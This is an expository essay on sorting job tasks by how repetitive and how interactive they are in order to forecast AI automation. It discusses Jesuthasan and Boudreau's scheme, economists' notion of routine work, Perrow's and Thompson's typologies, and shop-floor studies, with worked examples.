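# Interactive or Independent, Variable or Repetitive: Classifying Job Tasks to Judge What AI Will Automate

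## The two distinctions and the vocabulary of tasks

To judge which parts of a job a machine could take over, forecasters often begin by sorting them by whether a person does the work alone or with other people, and whether the work is much the same each time or different each time. A bank teller, for instance, counts out cash, checks balances, calms a customer whose account the bank has frozen and suggests a savings product to someone else. A cash machine can count out cash but can't calm the customer, so a single verdict on the teller's whole job would miss most of the differences that matter between tasks.

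The consultant Ravin Jesuthasan and the management professor John Boudreau built a scheme for managers around this idea in *Reinventing Jobs* (2018) and restated it in the article *How to break down work into tasks that can be automated* (2019). They break a job into tasks and place each one on three scales: repetitive to variable, independent to interactive, and physical to mental.

### The scheme and its examples

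Repetitive work, as Jesuthasan and Boudreau define it, is often predictable and routine, and criteria set beforehand determine how it goes. Variable work changes unpredictably, so the person doing it has to adapt the criteria and decision rules too. Independent work needs little or no collaboration or communication with others, while interactive work needs more of both and relies on communication skills and empathy. ("Routine" has its everyday meaning here. Economists use the word more narrowly, for a task that a machine can do by following explicit programmed rules.)

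Jesuthasan and Boudreau's example of repetitive work is the credit analyst, who gathers similar data for every loan application from bank records, credit rating agencies, government files and social media, and looks for the same red flags. They thought this work well suited to robotic process automation, which is software that carries out fixed steps in other programs. They wrote that it can do the analysis up to 15 times faster with almost no errors, though they cite no study for the figure. Their example of variable work is the human resources (HR) consultant, who has to customize the analytical tools because every client's problem is different. They expected much less from machines here, suggesting that AI might automate some of the analysis or learn from earlier client engagements.

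Their example of independent work was an accountant who prepares statutory reports for regulators. They predicted that process automation could gather and synthesize the information and that AI could do much of the analysis and produce certain basic reports. The call-center agent, who does interactive work, has to respond to each caller's emotions, needs and way of talking. They predicted that AI and sensors would detect the caller's emotions, analyze the request and pass relevant information to the agent, who could then serve the caller with more empathy. *How to Break Down Work into Tasks That Can Be Automated*, a summary by USC News on the website of Boudreau's university, claims that humans do interactive work best. The article claimed only that interactive work is generally less compatible with automation.

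These examples illustrate the scheme well but are weak evidence for it, because both attributes change together. The accountant works alone but also follows prescribed templates and decision rules, which makes the work repetitive. The call-center agent talks to people, but each caller is also different. The HR consultant, the example of variable work, can hardly diagnose a client's problem without talking to the client. So if machines handle the accountant's reports more easily than the agent's calls, we cannot tell whether this is because the accountant works independently or because the work is repetitive.

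The third scale, from physical to mental work, indicates what sort of machine a task would need more than how hard the task is to automate. Jesuthasan and Boudreau expected machines at both ends of it, with collaborative robots working alongside the assembler on a production line and software doing the accountant's mental work. The scale therefore needs less attention here, except where the evidence mixes it with the other two. For example, Kim, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, matched work tasks to AI patents and found that the tasks closest to incremental patents were disproportionately predictable, individual and physical.

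Kim and colleagues gave each task a yes-or-no label on each attribute, while Jesuthasan and Boudreau described a continuum. In *Reinventing jobs*, The People Space's account of the method for HR managers, the instruction is to ask "to what extent" a task falls to one side or the other. On a scale, loan processing where one application in fifty needs special handling sits slightly in from the repetitive end. A binary label would not distinguish it from work with no exceptions, although the exceptions may be the reason the bank employs an analyst there.

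Placing a task on the scales is only the first of four steps, so knowing that it is repetitive and independent isn't enough to decide whether to automate it. The second step is to work out what better performance of the task is worth to the organization. Jesuthasan gives the example of tax preparation in TLNT's *How to Know Which Jobs Should Be Automated*: filing a form well before the deadline adds nothing over filing it just in time, while spotting an obscure deduction can be worth a great deal. The third step is to choose a type of automation, whether process automation, AI or robots that work around people. In the fourth, managers decide whether the machine will replace the person in that task, help the person, or create new work. The book has a grid for making these choices, and its explanation of the grid, which O'Reilly excerpts, lists the attributes of a task as inputs alongside the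 payoff.

### Rule-following software and machine learning

The 2019 predictions depend heavily on the technology in question. Jesuthasan and Boudreau called repetitive work compatible with "well-established" tools, meaning process automation, and their hedges about variable work all concerned AI. Process automation and AI get their instructions in different ways.

With rule-following software, a person writes down the steps. TLNT's examples are updating payroll data and moving records from a spreadsheet into a customer database. To automate part of the credit analyst's work this way, someone would have to state the rule (say, flag any applicant whose debt payments exceed 40 percent of income), where the program finds each number, and what happens when a number is missing. The program then applies the rule to every application. If a case comes up that nobody foresaw, the program stops or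 gives a wrong answer. The economist David Autor (2013) argues in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* that automating a task takes more mastery of it than doing it. Workers can improvise when they meet an unexpected obstacle, but few machines could, so people had to make the task codifiable (able to be written down as explicit rules) before a machine could do it.

With machine learning, nobody has to write the rule down or even be able to state it. Developers collect examples, such as past loan applications with a record of who repaid, and adjust the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit those examples. They then run the model on new applications. In other cases they use feedback on the model's attempts instead of finished examples. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) conclude that models can now follow implicit rules learned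 from very large datasets, which has opened to automation mental tasks that economists had classed as non-routine. In their view, the old division between routine and non-routine tasks is no longer enough to understand how AI affects occupations.

This changes what the repetitive–variable scale measures. A programmer writing rules has to think of another rule for every new kind of case, so variability directly adds work. When a developer trains a model instead, varied cases are a problem mainly if the examples or feedback fail to cover them. Jesuthasan and Boudreau were aware of the difference, since their third step assigns machine learning to complex and non-routine tasks. But their claim that variable work is "generally less amenable to automation" fits rule-based software much better than trained models.

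### Tasks, jobs and occupations

Autor defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, such as reconciling a ledger. A skill is a worker's stock of capabilities for doing tasks. The distinction matters because a machine can take over a task without having anything like the skill a person would bring to it. A job is the set of tasks that one worker is employed to do, and an occupation is a class of jobs whose main tasks are highly similar. Official bodies, including the Maldives Ministry of Finance, use this definition of an occupation for their statistics. For example, "bank teller" is an occupation, and the post at the second window of a particular branch is a job.

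Most studies of AI and work take their tasks from the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a free database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It replaced the printed Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT), whose first edition appeared in 1939, according to the National Academies Press. O*NET has detailed data on 923 occupations and lists short statements of what people in each one do, such as "Calculate costs of orders, and charge or forward invoices to appropriate accounts." The current *Task Statements* file contains 18,838 of these statements, each attached to exactly one occupation. A task counts as "core" if it scores at least 67 percent on relevance and at least 3.0 on average importance; the rest are "supplemental". O*NET also groups the statements into some 2,000 more general work activities, then into 325 broader ones and finally into 41, so that researchers can compare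 tasks across occupations, such as an accountant's with a nurse's.

O*NET's data come largely from workers or occupational experts. According to its *What's New?* (2026), 912 occupations had data from these sources as of the August 2026 release. An O*NET profile describes an occupation, not any one person's job, so a teller in a two-person rural branch may spend the day quite differently from the profile. The file of task statements also does not label tasks as repetitive or interactive, so researchers who want those labels for single tasks have to add them.

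### Why a forecast about tasks is not a forecast about jobs

Three more terms describe what a technology might do to a task. Exposure is the degree to which the technology could do the task or speed it up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. One common test, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe, counts a task as highly exposed if a language model could halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. Automation means a machine does the task in place of a person, and augmentation means a machine helps a person do it. Both can happen in the same job. In Autor's example of airport gate agents, machines took over handing out boarding passes and assigning seats, while the same wave of technology helped the agents find alternative flights quickly and issue new tickets.

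Even for a single task, the line between automation and augmentation can be hard to draw. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) draws it from records of how people used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for O*NET tasks. A conversation counts towards automation if the user hands the work over or the model keeps working from feedback. It counts towards augmentation if the user learns, checks work or refines it together with the model. Each task is labeled according to which share is larger. The invoicing task is labeled automation, with 68 percent of conversations in that category and none in the other. Providing road information to motorists is labeled augmentation, but only by 56 percent to 39. Communicating traffic and crossing rules is also labeled automation, at 66 percent, but that figure describes what people asked of a chatbot when the subject came up and could be just as high if no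 crossing guard had been replaced.

Suppose a forecast is right that machines will take over all the cash handling at a bank where ten tellers each spend half their hours on it. The bank could then employ five tellers for the remaining work, keep all ten and have them sell more services, or use the savings to open branches and hire. All three outcomes are consistent with the forecast. Which one follows depends on how much more customers buy when the service gets cheaper or better, and on what else the bank finds for tellers to do. In practice, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note, tellers shifted from handling cash to customer service. Jesuthasan and Boudreau, in the opening chapter of Perlego's *Reinventing Jobs*, consider "How many teller jobs can be replaced?" the wrong question for a bank to ask about cash machines.

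Cost can also keep people in tasks that machines are able to do. Autor gives the example of Nissan, which used robots extensively to build cars in Japan but far more sparingly in India. Much the same technology was available in both countries, but Indian labor was cheap enough that hiring people made more sense. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that measures of exposure don't include wages, prices or investment costs, or estimate how likely anyone is to adopt the technology. They add that researchers disagree about what a high score implies for the worker. Some call it a risk of automation, but it could equally mean retraining for the same job.

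The measures are also based on how work is currently done, although firms often reorganize work when they adopt new technology. In an excerpt from *Reinventing Jobs*, Boudreau and Jesuthasan (2019) describe an oil rig driller whose work was traditionally repetitive, independent and physical, which they considered very compatible with automation. Sensors and AI took over much of that work. The driller moved to a climate-controlled cockpit to watch digital gauges and handle unusual situations, and specialized crews now time the maintenance that the driller once did by feel. The job survived, with more variable, interactive and mental work. Scoring the old tasks would have correctly identified what machines could do, but given little indication of what the driller would do afterwards.

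## What makes work repetitive or variable

When Jesuthasan and Boudreau call the credit analyst's work repetitive, they mean several things at once. The analyst does the task many times, one application looks much like the next, and the bank settled the criteria beforehand. In loan processing these properties go together, but in other work they come apart, and a forecast can depend on which of them the forecaster has in mind. People use "repetitive" for at least five:

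- How often the task recurs. A cashier scans items all day, while a payroll clerk closes the tax year once every twelve months, from the same checklist each time.
- How alike the cases are. A nurse who draws blood does nearly the same thing to every patient. A nurse who sorts emergency patients by urgency may see a sprain and then a stroke.
- How predictable the next case is. An orchestra plays different music every week, but the players get the program months ahead. A locksmith on night call opens similar doors without knowing where the next one will be.
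- Whether anyone can write the rules down. Payroll deductions follow published formulas, but nobody has a formula for telling when a joke has offended a customer.
- How much discretion the worker has. Faced with the same complaint about an overdraft fee, a teller at one bank may waive it, while a teller at another has to refuse.

Recurrence, likeness and predictability describe the cases a worker handles. Codifiability depends on what people know about the method, and discretion depends on what the employer allows. A manager can therefore remove discretion while the cases stay as varied as before. Eurofound's *Fewer routine jobs but more routine work* reports that in surveys, European workers in most types of jobs, including high-skilled ones, describe more routine in their work than they used to. That could mean that employers have tightened their standards and procedures, even if clients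 and patients are no more alike.

Workers can also judge repetitiveness very differently from programmers. In 2008 Autor and the sociologist Michael Handel used a US household survey to ask people how much of their workday they spent on short, repetitive tasks. Managers and professionals reported little, but workers in food service, cleaning and security reported about as much as clerks, and transport workers reported substantially more. This surprised Autor, who had meant the question to identify work that computers could do. Mopping a floor is repetitive to a janitor, but a machine has to recognize what is on the floor and adapt to the room, which was still a daunting problem when Autor wrote in 2013. He concluded that workers can't reliably rate how codifiable their tasks are.

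### Routine tasks and tacit knowledge

Economists mostly call work "routine" if it can be codified, meaning that machines can do it by following explicit programmed rules. This narrow usage goes back to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), whose examples include monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line and moving a windshield into place on an assembly line. The paper treats repetition as the reason such tasks can be programmed. They require "methodical repetition of an unwavering procedure", so a programmer can specify the whole procedure in advance.

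Work counts as repetitive only if its procedure repeats, and a task can recur many times a day without a procedure that anyone can state. Autor and colleagues give driving through city traffic and reading the scrawled handwriting on a personal check as examples of nonroutine tasks, even though a taxi driver drives through city traffic all day and a clerk in a bank's back office could read hundreds of checks in a shift.

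They took their explanation from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell" and called such knowledge tacit. Suppose the clerk sees at once that a squiggle is a 7 and not a 1. If asked how, the clerk might mention the crossbar, but many people write a 7 without one and the clerk reads those correctly too, so that rule can't be how the clerk recognizes a 7. Polanyi made the same point about driving, where schooling in the theory of the motorcar can't replace the driver's skill.

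Polanyi's point is about people, and it implies a limit on machines only with a further premise. Susskind (2017), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, sets out the argument that people do nonroutine tasks with knowledge they can't articulate, while a machine needs explicit rules from someone who understands how people do the task, so nobody can program a machine to do these tasks. But the premise that the rules must come from someone with that understanding can be false even if Polanyi is right. Susskind's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It searched about 200 million moves a second and didn't reproduce a grandmaster's intuition.

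Autor and colleagues knew that a machine can do a job without doing it the way a person does. They point out that cash machines took over much of the teller's work without being able to verify a signature. They also describe the need for explicit instructions as a constraint "at present". Machines now read handwritten checks and drive taxis through city traffic, although drivers can't explain how they drive any better than before.

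### The circularity objection

If "routine" means "programmable", the claim that computers take over routine tasks is close to saying that computers take over what computers can do. The claim still has some content, because firms don't always pay to automate programmable tasks, as Nissan's plants in India show, and because the 2003 paper's economic model makes predictions about employment that could have turned out false. But the label doesn't help anyone predict what machines will be able to do next, because they would already need to know that to decide which tasks are routine.

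The sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer (2016), in *Robots, Industry 4.0 and humans*, complains that studies of this kind sometimes treat routine as a quality of the work and sometimes as an assumption about whether a machine could do it. Mihaylov and Tijdens (2019), in *Measuring the Routine and Non-Routine Task Content...*, openly treat it as the second. They judged whether computer-controlled technology could replace people in each of 3,264 tasks from the international classification of occupations, and labeled a task routine if it could. In about 16 percent of the occupations, at least 70 percent of the tasks were routine, and they placed those occupations at high risk of automation. This is a useful inventory of what two researchers thought computers could do in 2019, but it can't be evidence that routine work is at greater risk, because they used the same judgment to label tasks routine and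 to rate the risk.

People can also relabel a task as routine after a machine has done it. Susskind writes that when machines began to do tasks classed as nonroutine, economists argued that the tasks had been more routine than anyone realized. On this view, a program that predicts a judge's decisions from the characteristics of cases has made the judge's tacit procedure explicit. But if people relabel every task that a machine manages to do, the machine's success can't count as evidence against the theory that machines do only routine tasks.

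Susskind prefers to ask whether a task is "routinisable", meaning someone can compose a routine for a machine to do it, whether or not people do it that way. This drops the mistaken assumption that machines have to imitate people, but I'm wary of treating it as an answer to the circularity.

Routinisable tasks are by definition tasks that machines can do, so the term helps with forecasting only if someone specifies which features make a task routinisable and checks for them in advance.

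A better reply is to measure repetitiveness separately, before the technology arrives. Researchers could time each cycle of work or have observers rate how much the cases differ, and fix the scores before anyone knows what the new machines can do. A forecast based on those scores could then turn out to be wrong. Autor's own suggestion meets only part of this standard. He would ask workers which common tasks they do and have outside experts classify those tasks as routine or not. A janitor would not have to judge what robots can do, but the experts' opinions of machines would again affect the score.

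Haslberger (2021), in *Rethinking the measurement of occupational task content*, comes closer, with an index built from a survey of European workers. Its items cover repetitive hand or arm movements, short repetitive tasks of under one minute and under ten minutes, monotonous tasks, and having to meet precise quality standards. None of them mentions machines. Much of the earlier literature rated office clerks as the most routine occupation, but this index puts them near the middle. Haslberger attributes this to computers changing clerks' work since the 1970s and to clerks taking over tasks from managers. The item on quality standards is the weakest. Haslberger uses it as a sign that work can be codified, but a precise standard for the result doesn't specify how to reach it, and a watchmaker, for example, can meet very fine tolerances by feel.

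In *Routine-biased technical change and job polarization in Europe*, Fernández Macías and Hurley (2017) built their own measures of tasks and found that routine work was not concentrated in middle-skilled jobs. Many economists had expected that it would be, and that computers would therefore shrink the middle of the labor market.

### Perrow's two dimensions

The sociologist Charles Perrow had proposed a cleaner split in 1967, in an article on how to compare organizations. Perrow looked at how many exceptions people meet in their work, meaning cases that strike them as unfamiliar, and at what they do when they meet one. If the problem is analyzable, they can work out the answer by a known, systematic method, such as looking it up or calculating it. If it isn't, they fall back on experience, judgment or intuition. Crossing the two gives four kinds of work, which Perrow illustrated with industries:

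| | Analyzable problems | Unanalyzable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Few exceptions | Routine (screws and bolts) | Craft (specialty glass) |
| Many exceptions | Engineering (heavy machinery) | Nonroutine (aerospace) |

"Repetitive" can mean that the cases are alike or that the method can be written down as rules, and the scheme separates the two. A maker of heavy machinery may get a different order from every customer, but its engineers can still calculate each design. A glassblower may make the same vase all year and be unable to explain how to rescue one that starts to sag. Neither dimension is defined by what machines can do, so a forecast of automation based on them isn't true by definition.

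Perrow's scheme has limits as a tool for scoring tasks. He was classifying the technology of whole organizations. An exception is whatever the worker finds unfamiliar, so a trainee and a veteran could give the same task different scores. Analyzability concerns the search for a solution when something unusual turns up, but even in ordinary cases the check clerk relies on knowledge the clerk can't state. The scheme also doesn't measure how often a task recurs, which matters a great deal to a firm deciding whether a machine would pay for itself.

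### A surgeon, a tax calculation and a translator

A surgeon's thousandth cataract operation is repetitive work in the everyday sense. The surgeon makes a small incision, breaks up the clouded lens with ultrasound, removes it and inserts an artificial one. The task recurs often, most eyes are alike, and an examination beforehand reveals many of the difficult ones. The work isn't routine in the 2003 sense, though, because a textbook can list the steps but can't fully specify how the surgeon's hands should respond to the feel of the tissue. It best fits Perrow's "craft" category: exceptions are few, but the surgeon relies heavily on experience when, say, the membrane around the lens tears. All this repetition would be little help to rule-following software, but it might greatly help a machine that learns from recorded operations, because earlier eyes are a good guide to the next one.

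A tax calculation, by contrast, uses the same method whatever the inputs. Suppose the tax is 10 percent on the first $10,000 of income and 20 percent on the rest. Someone who earns $37,412 owes $1,000 plus 20 percent of $27,412, or $6,482.40. Someone who earns $8,950 owes $895. Hardly any two taxpayers have the same figures, but the same two lines of arithmetic cover all of them, including incomes nobody has ever reported. The work is therefore repetitive by Jesuthasan and Boudreau's criterion and routine by the economists'. An unusual income isn't an exception in Perrow's terms, because the rule already covers it. Deciding whether a spare bedroom counts as a home office is a different task, and a forecaster who groups both under "prepare tax returns" will misjudge one of them.

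Translation is harder to classify. The task recurs with every sentence, but almost every sentence is new, and the right wording depends on who is speaking, to whom and why. Grammar books and dictionaries record part of the method. In 1999 the computer scientist Patrick Winston, whom Autor and colleagues quote, observed that "idioms, metaphors, convoluted syntax, or ungrammatical expressions" derailed the language programs of the day. That makes translation a nonroutine task, which was the correct classification for software with hand-written rules. Programs trained on examples now translate idioms and bad grammar well, though no one has written down the missing rules. Classifying translation as variable and nonroutine therefore helped forecasters predict the limits of rule-based software, but was of very little help in predicting what trained programs could do.

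How repetitive translation is also depends on the text. A translator working on a washing machine manual may find that most of the sentences match last year's edition, while a poem has few precedents. Some manufacturers write their manuals in short sentences with a restricted vocabulary, partly to make them easier to translate. This makes the translator's work less variable, even though the translator's skill hasn't changed.

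### Changing the environment instead of the machine

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, observed in 1960 that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility, as Autor and colleagues paraphrase him. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes Simon's original words, "We can adapt organism to environment or environment to organism," and illustrates them with the crossing of the American continent. Early explorers walked and climbed, because human legs can cope with almost any ground. Locomotives can't, so the railroad companies laid tracks, which let an inflexible machine carry far more than any party of walkers.

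A task's variability depends partly on where people do it. Fitting a windshield in a repair shop is variable work because the cars differ in model, age and rust. On an assembly line, the same model arrives in the same position every time, which is why Autor and colleagues could list the task as routine. Someone may be right that the repair shop's version is too variable for a robot, but overlook that a robot could do the task in a factory.

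Preparing the environment is expensive, so it generally pays only at high volume, and it never removes all the variation. Langlois notes that the faster a production system runs, the more vulnerable it is to whatever variation remains. A single part of the wrong shape may stop the whole line. Firms therefore place people between the machinery and the unpredictable world outside. The economist Frank Knight similarly observed in 1921 that machines inevitably take over purely routine operations, but the person tending the machine nearly always keeps some part of the task that requires conscious judgment.

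### Improvisation in repetitive jobs

Pfeiffer looked for this judgment in assembly work, which forecasters often treat as a prime example of routine. The study used 62 interviews in five German companies, begun in 2006, along with group discussions and some observation of whole shifts. One worker described adjusting a station by loosening a screw slightly, watching how the machine reacted and turning it back, sometimes several times, because the parts aren't always the same and the tools wear down. Another said workers move a badly placed switch by a millimeter themselves because fetching an electrician would take too long. Experienced workers also noticed small changes in the noise of the shop floor and could tell which of them meant trouble. Managers often missed this work because prevented faults don't appear in the records as downtime.

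Pfeiffer saw something similar in a highly automated car-body plant, where by 2015 there was one robot for every worker. A worker who looked after eight robots stepped in 20 to 30 times during a normal shift, mostly to prevent faults. That is once every 16 to 24 minutes if a shift lasts eight hours. An occupational profile that describes the job as watching robots weld would leave out almost all of these interventions.

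Interviews like these are good evidence that improvisation exists in jobs that economists code as routine, but weaker evidence of how much of the work it makes up, especially as Pfeiffer set out to find it and most of the fieldwork dates from before 2009. In *The 'Future of Employment' on the Shop Floor*, Pfeiffer later found that nonroutine work was important in production jobs more widely, and concluded that whether robots or algorithms can take over such work "is not a question of routine". The car-body plant suggests a more limited conclusion, that improvisation made the remaining workers hard to replace but did not keep the plant from needing fewer of them. Its workforce shrank by 32 percent between 2001 and 2014 while automation rose by 25 percent, though strong unions helped to prevent layoffs.

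A forecaster could respond by dividing the job into smaller tasks, so that fitting a part is one task and listening for a failing machine is another. Pfeiffer's account makes this difficult, because experienced workers often check as they work, feeling whether a part is slightly off while they insert it. If a robot takes over the insertion, the plant also loses that check and has to replace it with a sensor or a person.

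## What makes work independent or interactive

Assembly workers in Pfeiffer's study moved a switch themselves instead of fetching an electrician, so they did alone a task that would otherwise have involved a second person. Whether a task is interactive therefore depends partly on how people divide up the work.

It also depends on what "interactive" means. Jesuthasan and Boudreau put communication, collaboration and empathy into a single definition, although a task can need any one of them without the others. At least four features lead people to call a task interactive:

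- Contact. The worker has to talk or write to someone to do the task.
- Interdependence. What one person achieves depends on what another person does.
- Social skill. To succeed, the worker has to read people's feelings and intentions, or move them to do something, such as calm down or sign a contract.
- Human presence. The customer is paying partly for a person to be there.

A supermarket cashier has contact with hundreds of shoppers a day but little interdependence with anyone. If the next checkout closes, the line gets longer, but the cashier scans items and takes payment as before. Even a surly cashier can do both accurately. Some shoppers enjoy chatting, but few would pay extra for it.

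An engineer who designs a car door is in nearly the opposite position. If a colleague moves the hinge, the door no longer fits. Yet the two may hardly speak, because they work from the same computer model and can see each other's changes. *Organization design* (Puranam, Raveendran and Knudsen, 2012) argues that people who depend on each other need not exchange information. In its framework, the need depends on whether each has to predict what the other will do. With a fixed drawing of the hinge, the door designer knows what to expect without a conversation.

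A therapist's work has all four features. The session consists of talk, and each question depends on the client's last answer. The therapist has to notice what the client avoids. Many clients also want a person to listen to them, which a leaflet with the same advice can't do.

Forecasters should distinguish these features because each raises a different problem for automation. Contact requires only a channel, such as a phone line or a screen. Interdependence requires up-to-date information about other people's work, and social skill requires some way to interpret people and influence them. Presence is different because a machine could do everything else perfectly and still not supply it, as long as customers care who is there.

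### Thompson's three types of interdependence

In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the sociologist James Thompson gave the standard account of interdependence, which distinguishes three types. *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design* (Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati, 2020) reproduces his definitions.

In pooled interdependence, each part contributes separately to the whole. Thompson's example is an organization with branches in Tuscaloosa, Oshkosh and Kokomo. The branches may never deal with one another, but if one fails badly enough, it can bring down the whole organization. Such an organization coordinates by standardization. If every branch of a bank follows the same lending rules, head office can add up their loans without the branches having to consult one another.

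Sequential interdependence runs in one direction. A plant in Keokuk makes parts that a plant in Tucumcari assembles. Keokuk has to act first, and if Tucumcari stops assembling, Keokuk has nowhere to send its parts. The organization coordinates them by plan, meaning a schedule of what each plant delivers and when. Somebody has to draw up and revise the schedule, but while it holds, the plants need very little communication with each other.

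In reciprocal interdependence, each side's output is the other's input. Thompson's example is an airline's operations and maintenance units. Operations sends worn aircraft to maintenance, which sends usable ones back. If a mechanic finds a crack, operations has to find another plane, and that may change which aircraft the mechanics work on next. The two units can't schedule this in advance, so they coordinate by mutual adjustment, which means they exchange new information as they work and change their plans to fit.

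Each type of interdependence includes the ones before it. Keokuk and Tucumcari also depend on how the whole company does, as the branches do, and reciprocal units have sequential ties as well. Coordination takes more effort at each step. Thompson therefore expected organizations to put reciprocally interdependent positions close together in small local groups with some autonomy, as listed in Nickols (2019), *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*.

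Only mutual adjustment needs constant communication, so a lot of interdependent work counts as independent on Jesuthasan and Boudreau's scale. Another of the propositions covers how organizations judge their units when nobody fully understands what causes good results. Where rules control the interdependence, managers check whether a unit follows the rules, and where a schedule controls it, they check whether the unit meets its quotas. Under mutual adjustment, they go by how much confidence neighboring units express in it. A developer could test a machine against a rule or a quota fairly easily, but testing it against the maintenance crew's confidence would be harder.

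Thompson was writing about whole units of an organization, and the types are harder to use as a score for tasks. Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, object that they only give a ranking. They quote an earlier challenge: "are three pooled interdependencies greater or less than one reciprocal interdependency?" Their alternative is an index of how far one party's results depend on another's actions:

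dependence = (F² + B²) / (R² + F² + B²)

R is the effect of a manager's own choice on that manager's results. F is the effect of the other manager's choice on those same results, whatever the first manager chooses. B is the effect of how the two choices combine, such as a gain when both managers make the same decision.

Suppose a new customer with an unknown credit record places an order. The sales manager, whose pay depends on sales volume, gains 5 if the credit manager approves it and can do nothing else to affect the result. F is 5 and the other terms are zero, so the sales manager's dependence is 25/25, or 1. The credit manager loses 4 by approving a risky order but gains 2 by making the same decision as the sales manager. R is 4 and B is 2, so the credit manager's dependence is 4/20, or 0.2. (Victor and Blackburn give 0.33, which is the answer without the squares.)

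These payoffs are invented, and in most workplaces nobody could supply real ones, so the index is of little use for scoring thousands of tasks. But it does show that dependence between two people can be unequal. The credit manager could decide from the file without speaking to anyone, while the sales manager has strong reason to argue the case in person, so a single label for "the approval of orders" would fit only one of them.

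Employers can also change how interdependent their workers are. Raveendran and colleagues cite the psychologist Ruth Wageman, who studied maintenance and repair teams at Xerox and pointed out that a manufacturer can give each worker a separate part of the product, or train everyone in all the parts and have them build the whole together. If a single worker does two interdependent tasks, the tasks still depend on each other, but no conversation is needed to coordinate them. Malone and Crowston (1990), in *What is Coordination Theory*, came to the same view. After first defining coordination as something that needs several actors, they decided that it arises whenever activities depend on each other, "even if only one actor performs all of them."

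Some of the talk in a job happens only because no one person has the time or training to do both halves of the work. A machine that did both wouldn't need that talk, so the amount people talk while working is weaker evidence that a machine would have to talk too.

### Interaction that is the task and interaction that serves it

An accountant who emails a client for a missing bank statement is communicating only to get the tax return done. If the client had sent the statement unprompted, the email would have been unnecessary. In a therapy session, however, the interaction is the task, so a therapist who received a full written history beforehand would still have to hold the session.

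Crowston, Rubleske and Howison (2005), in *Coordination Theory*, analyze waiters' work as managing a dependency between cooking and eating. The dependency has three parts: the food has to suit the diner, it has to get from the kitchen to the table, and the diner can't start until it is ready. The waiter handles the first by taking an order and the second by carrying plates. Separating these functions from the person who performs them makes it easier to think of other ways to perform them. Restaurants had already replaced the cook's shout of "Order up!" with bells, numbered lights and pagers. Crowston and colleagues imagined giving diners a terminal that would send orders straight to the kitchen, and they had seen an internet café where customers ordered coffee and cakes through its website.

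They also mention restaurants where "runners" carry the food. The kitchen could page the waiter to meet the runner at the table and present the dish, so that diners still seem to have a single server. The food would arrive just as hot without the waiter, so a restaurant that does this presumably thinks its diners are paying for some human attention along with the meal. The same few words at the table can therefore help get the task done in a café and be part of what diners pay for in an expensive restaurant.

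In many conversations, people gather information and build trust at the same time. A form could ask a patient how much they drink, but the patient may give a more accurate answer to a doctor who has spent five minutes earning some trust. Before treating an exchange as mere data collection, a forecaster would need to check whether the data would be as good without the conversation.

### Colleagues, customers and the written word

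An employer has a lot of control over how colleagues interact. It can train both sides, give them the same forms and tell them when to meet. It can also try to improve their relationships. In an interview with Social Science Space, Jody Hoffer Gittell, Rendelle Bolton and Caroline Logan describe a theory that shared goals, shared knowledge and mutual respect help people in different specialties communicate with each other in a timely and accurate way.

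Customers are harder to organize because they don't know the organization's procedures and they call when it suits them. *Reducing Uncertainty* (Kamps and Pólos, 1999) formalizes Thompson's theory that organizations try to seal off their core work from outside disturbances and surround it with units that handle what comes in and goes out. An insurer's call center and claims forms shield the people who calculate the payments in this way. The calculation looks independent partly because somebody else has already dealt with the customer. A hospital can't seal off its core work in the same way, because the patient's condition determines which skills the staff have to combine next.

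Customer contact often makes work variable, but not always. People buying train tickets at a counter mostly want the same few things, while a colleague in the middle of a reorganization may want something new every day.

The medium also affects how interactive a task is. A spoken conversation needs both people at the same time, and Malone and Crowston treat simultaneity as a distinct kind of interdependence, which people manage by synchronizing their activities. An email can be answered later. It also leaves a record that a developer could use as a training example, whereas most talk across a counter leaves none. But an email lacks the tone of voice that might have revealed that the customer was about to leave. Live text chat falls between the two, since both people have to be present but neither can hear the other.

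### Four hard cases

Jesuthasan and Boudreau use the call-center agent as their example of interactive work, and every call involves contact. The other features vary from call to call, so "answer customer calls" is too broad a task to have one label. To reset a password, the agent checks the caller's identity and follows a procedure, and the caller mostly wants to finish quickly. To close the account of a caller's dead husband, the agent needs tact, and the widow may well want to talk to a person. The agents' interdependence is mostly pooled, since they follow the same rules and seldom need each other.

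An air traffic controller also talks for much of the shift, and the interdependence with pilots is reciprocal because each instruction depends on where the aircraft are and changes where they go next. But controllers and pilots use standard phrases, and pilots read instructions back, so that safety depends as little as possible on how well anyone speaks. A good controller may still notice from a pilot's hesitation that the pilot has misunderstood. Passengers aren't paying for a human voice on the radio. They might want a human to be responsible for the decisions, but that is a separate reason to keep a human controller. By Jesuthasan and Boudreau's definition, the work is highly interactive if judged by communication and much less so if judged by empathy.

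Counting hours could misclassify a politician's ghostwriter as independent, because the ghostwriter may spend months alone at a desk but gets the material from interviews. Getting a guarded politician to say something new takes considerable social skill. Drafts then go back and forth until the politician accepts them, which makes the interdependence reciprocal. Readers pay partly for the politician's presence, while the ghostwriter's job is to stay out of sight. The work is easier to classify when split into tasks: interviewing is interactive, drafting a chapter from the transcripts is mostly independent, and revising it lies in between.

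The entry "grade essays" in a list of tasks could describe either independent or interactive work. In both cases, the teacher has no contact with the students while grading. Ranking ten thousand exam scripts is independent in nearly every sense, and exam boards often hide the candidates' names to keep it that way. But if the teacher is grading to help a class write better, the comments are part of a continuing exchange with the students. The teacher has to judge how much criticism a discouraged fourteen-year-old can take, and next month's essay depends on that judgment. Some students may also try harder because they know that a particular person will read their work.

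### When the other party is a machine

When a customer's AI agent calls a call center instead of the customer, the human who answers may say the same words they would have said to the customer. But if interactive work means communicating with other people, the work is no longer interactive.

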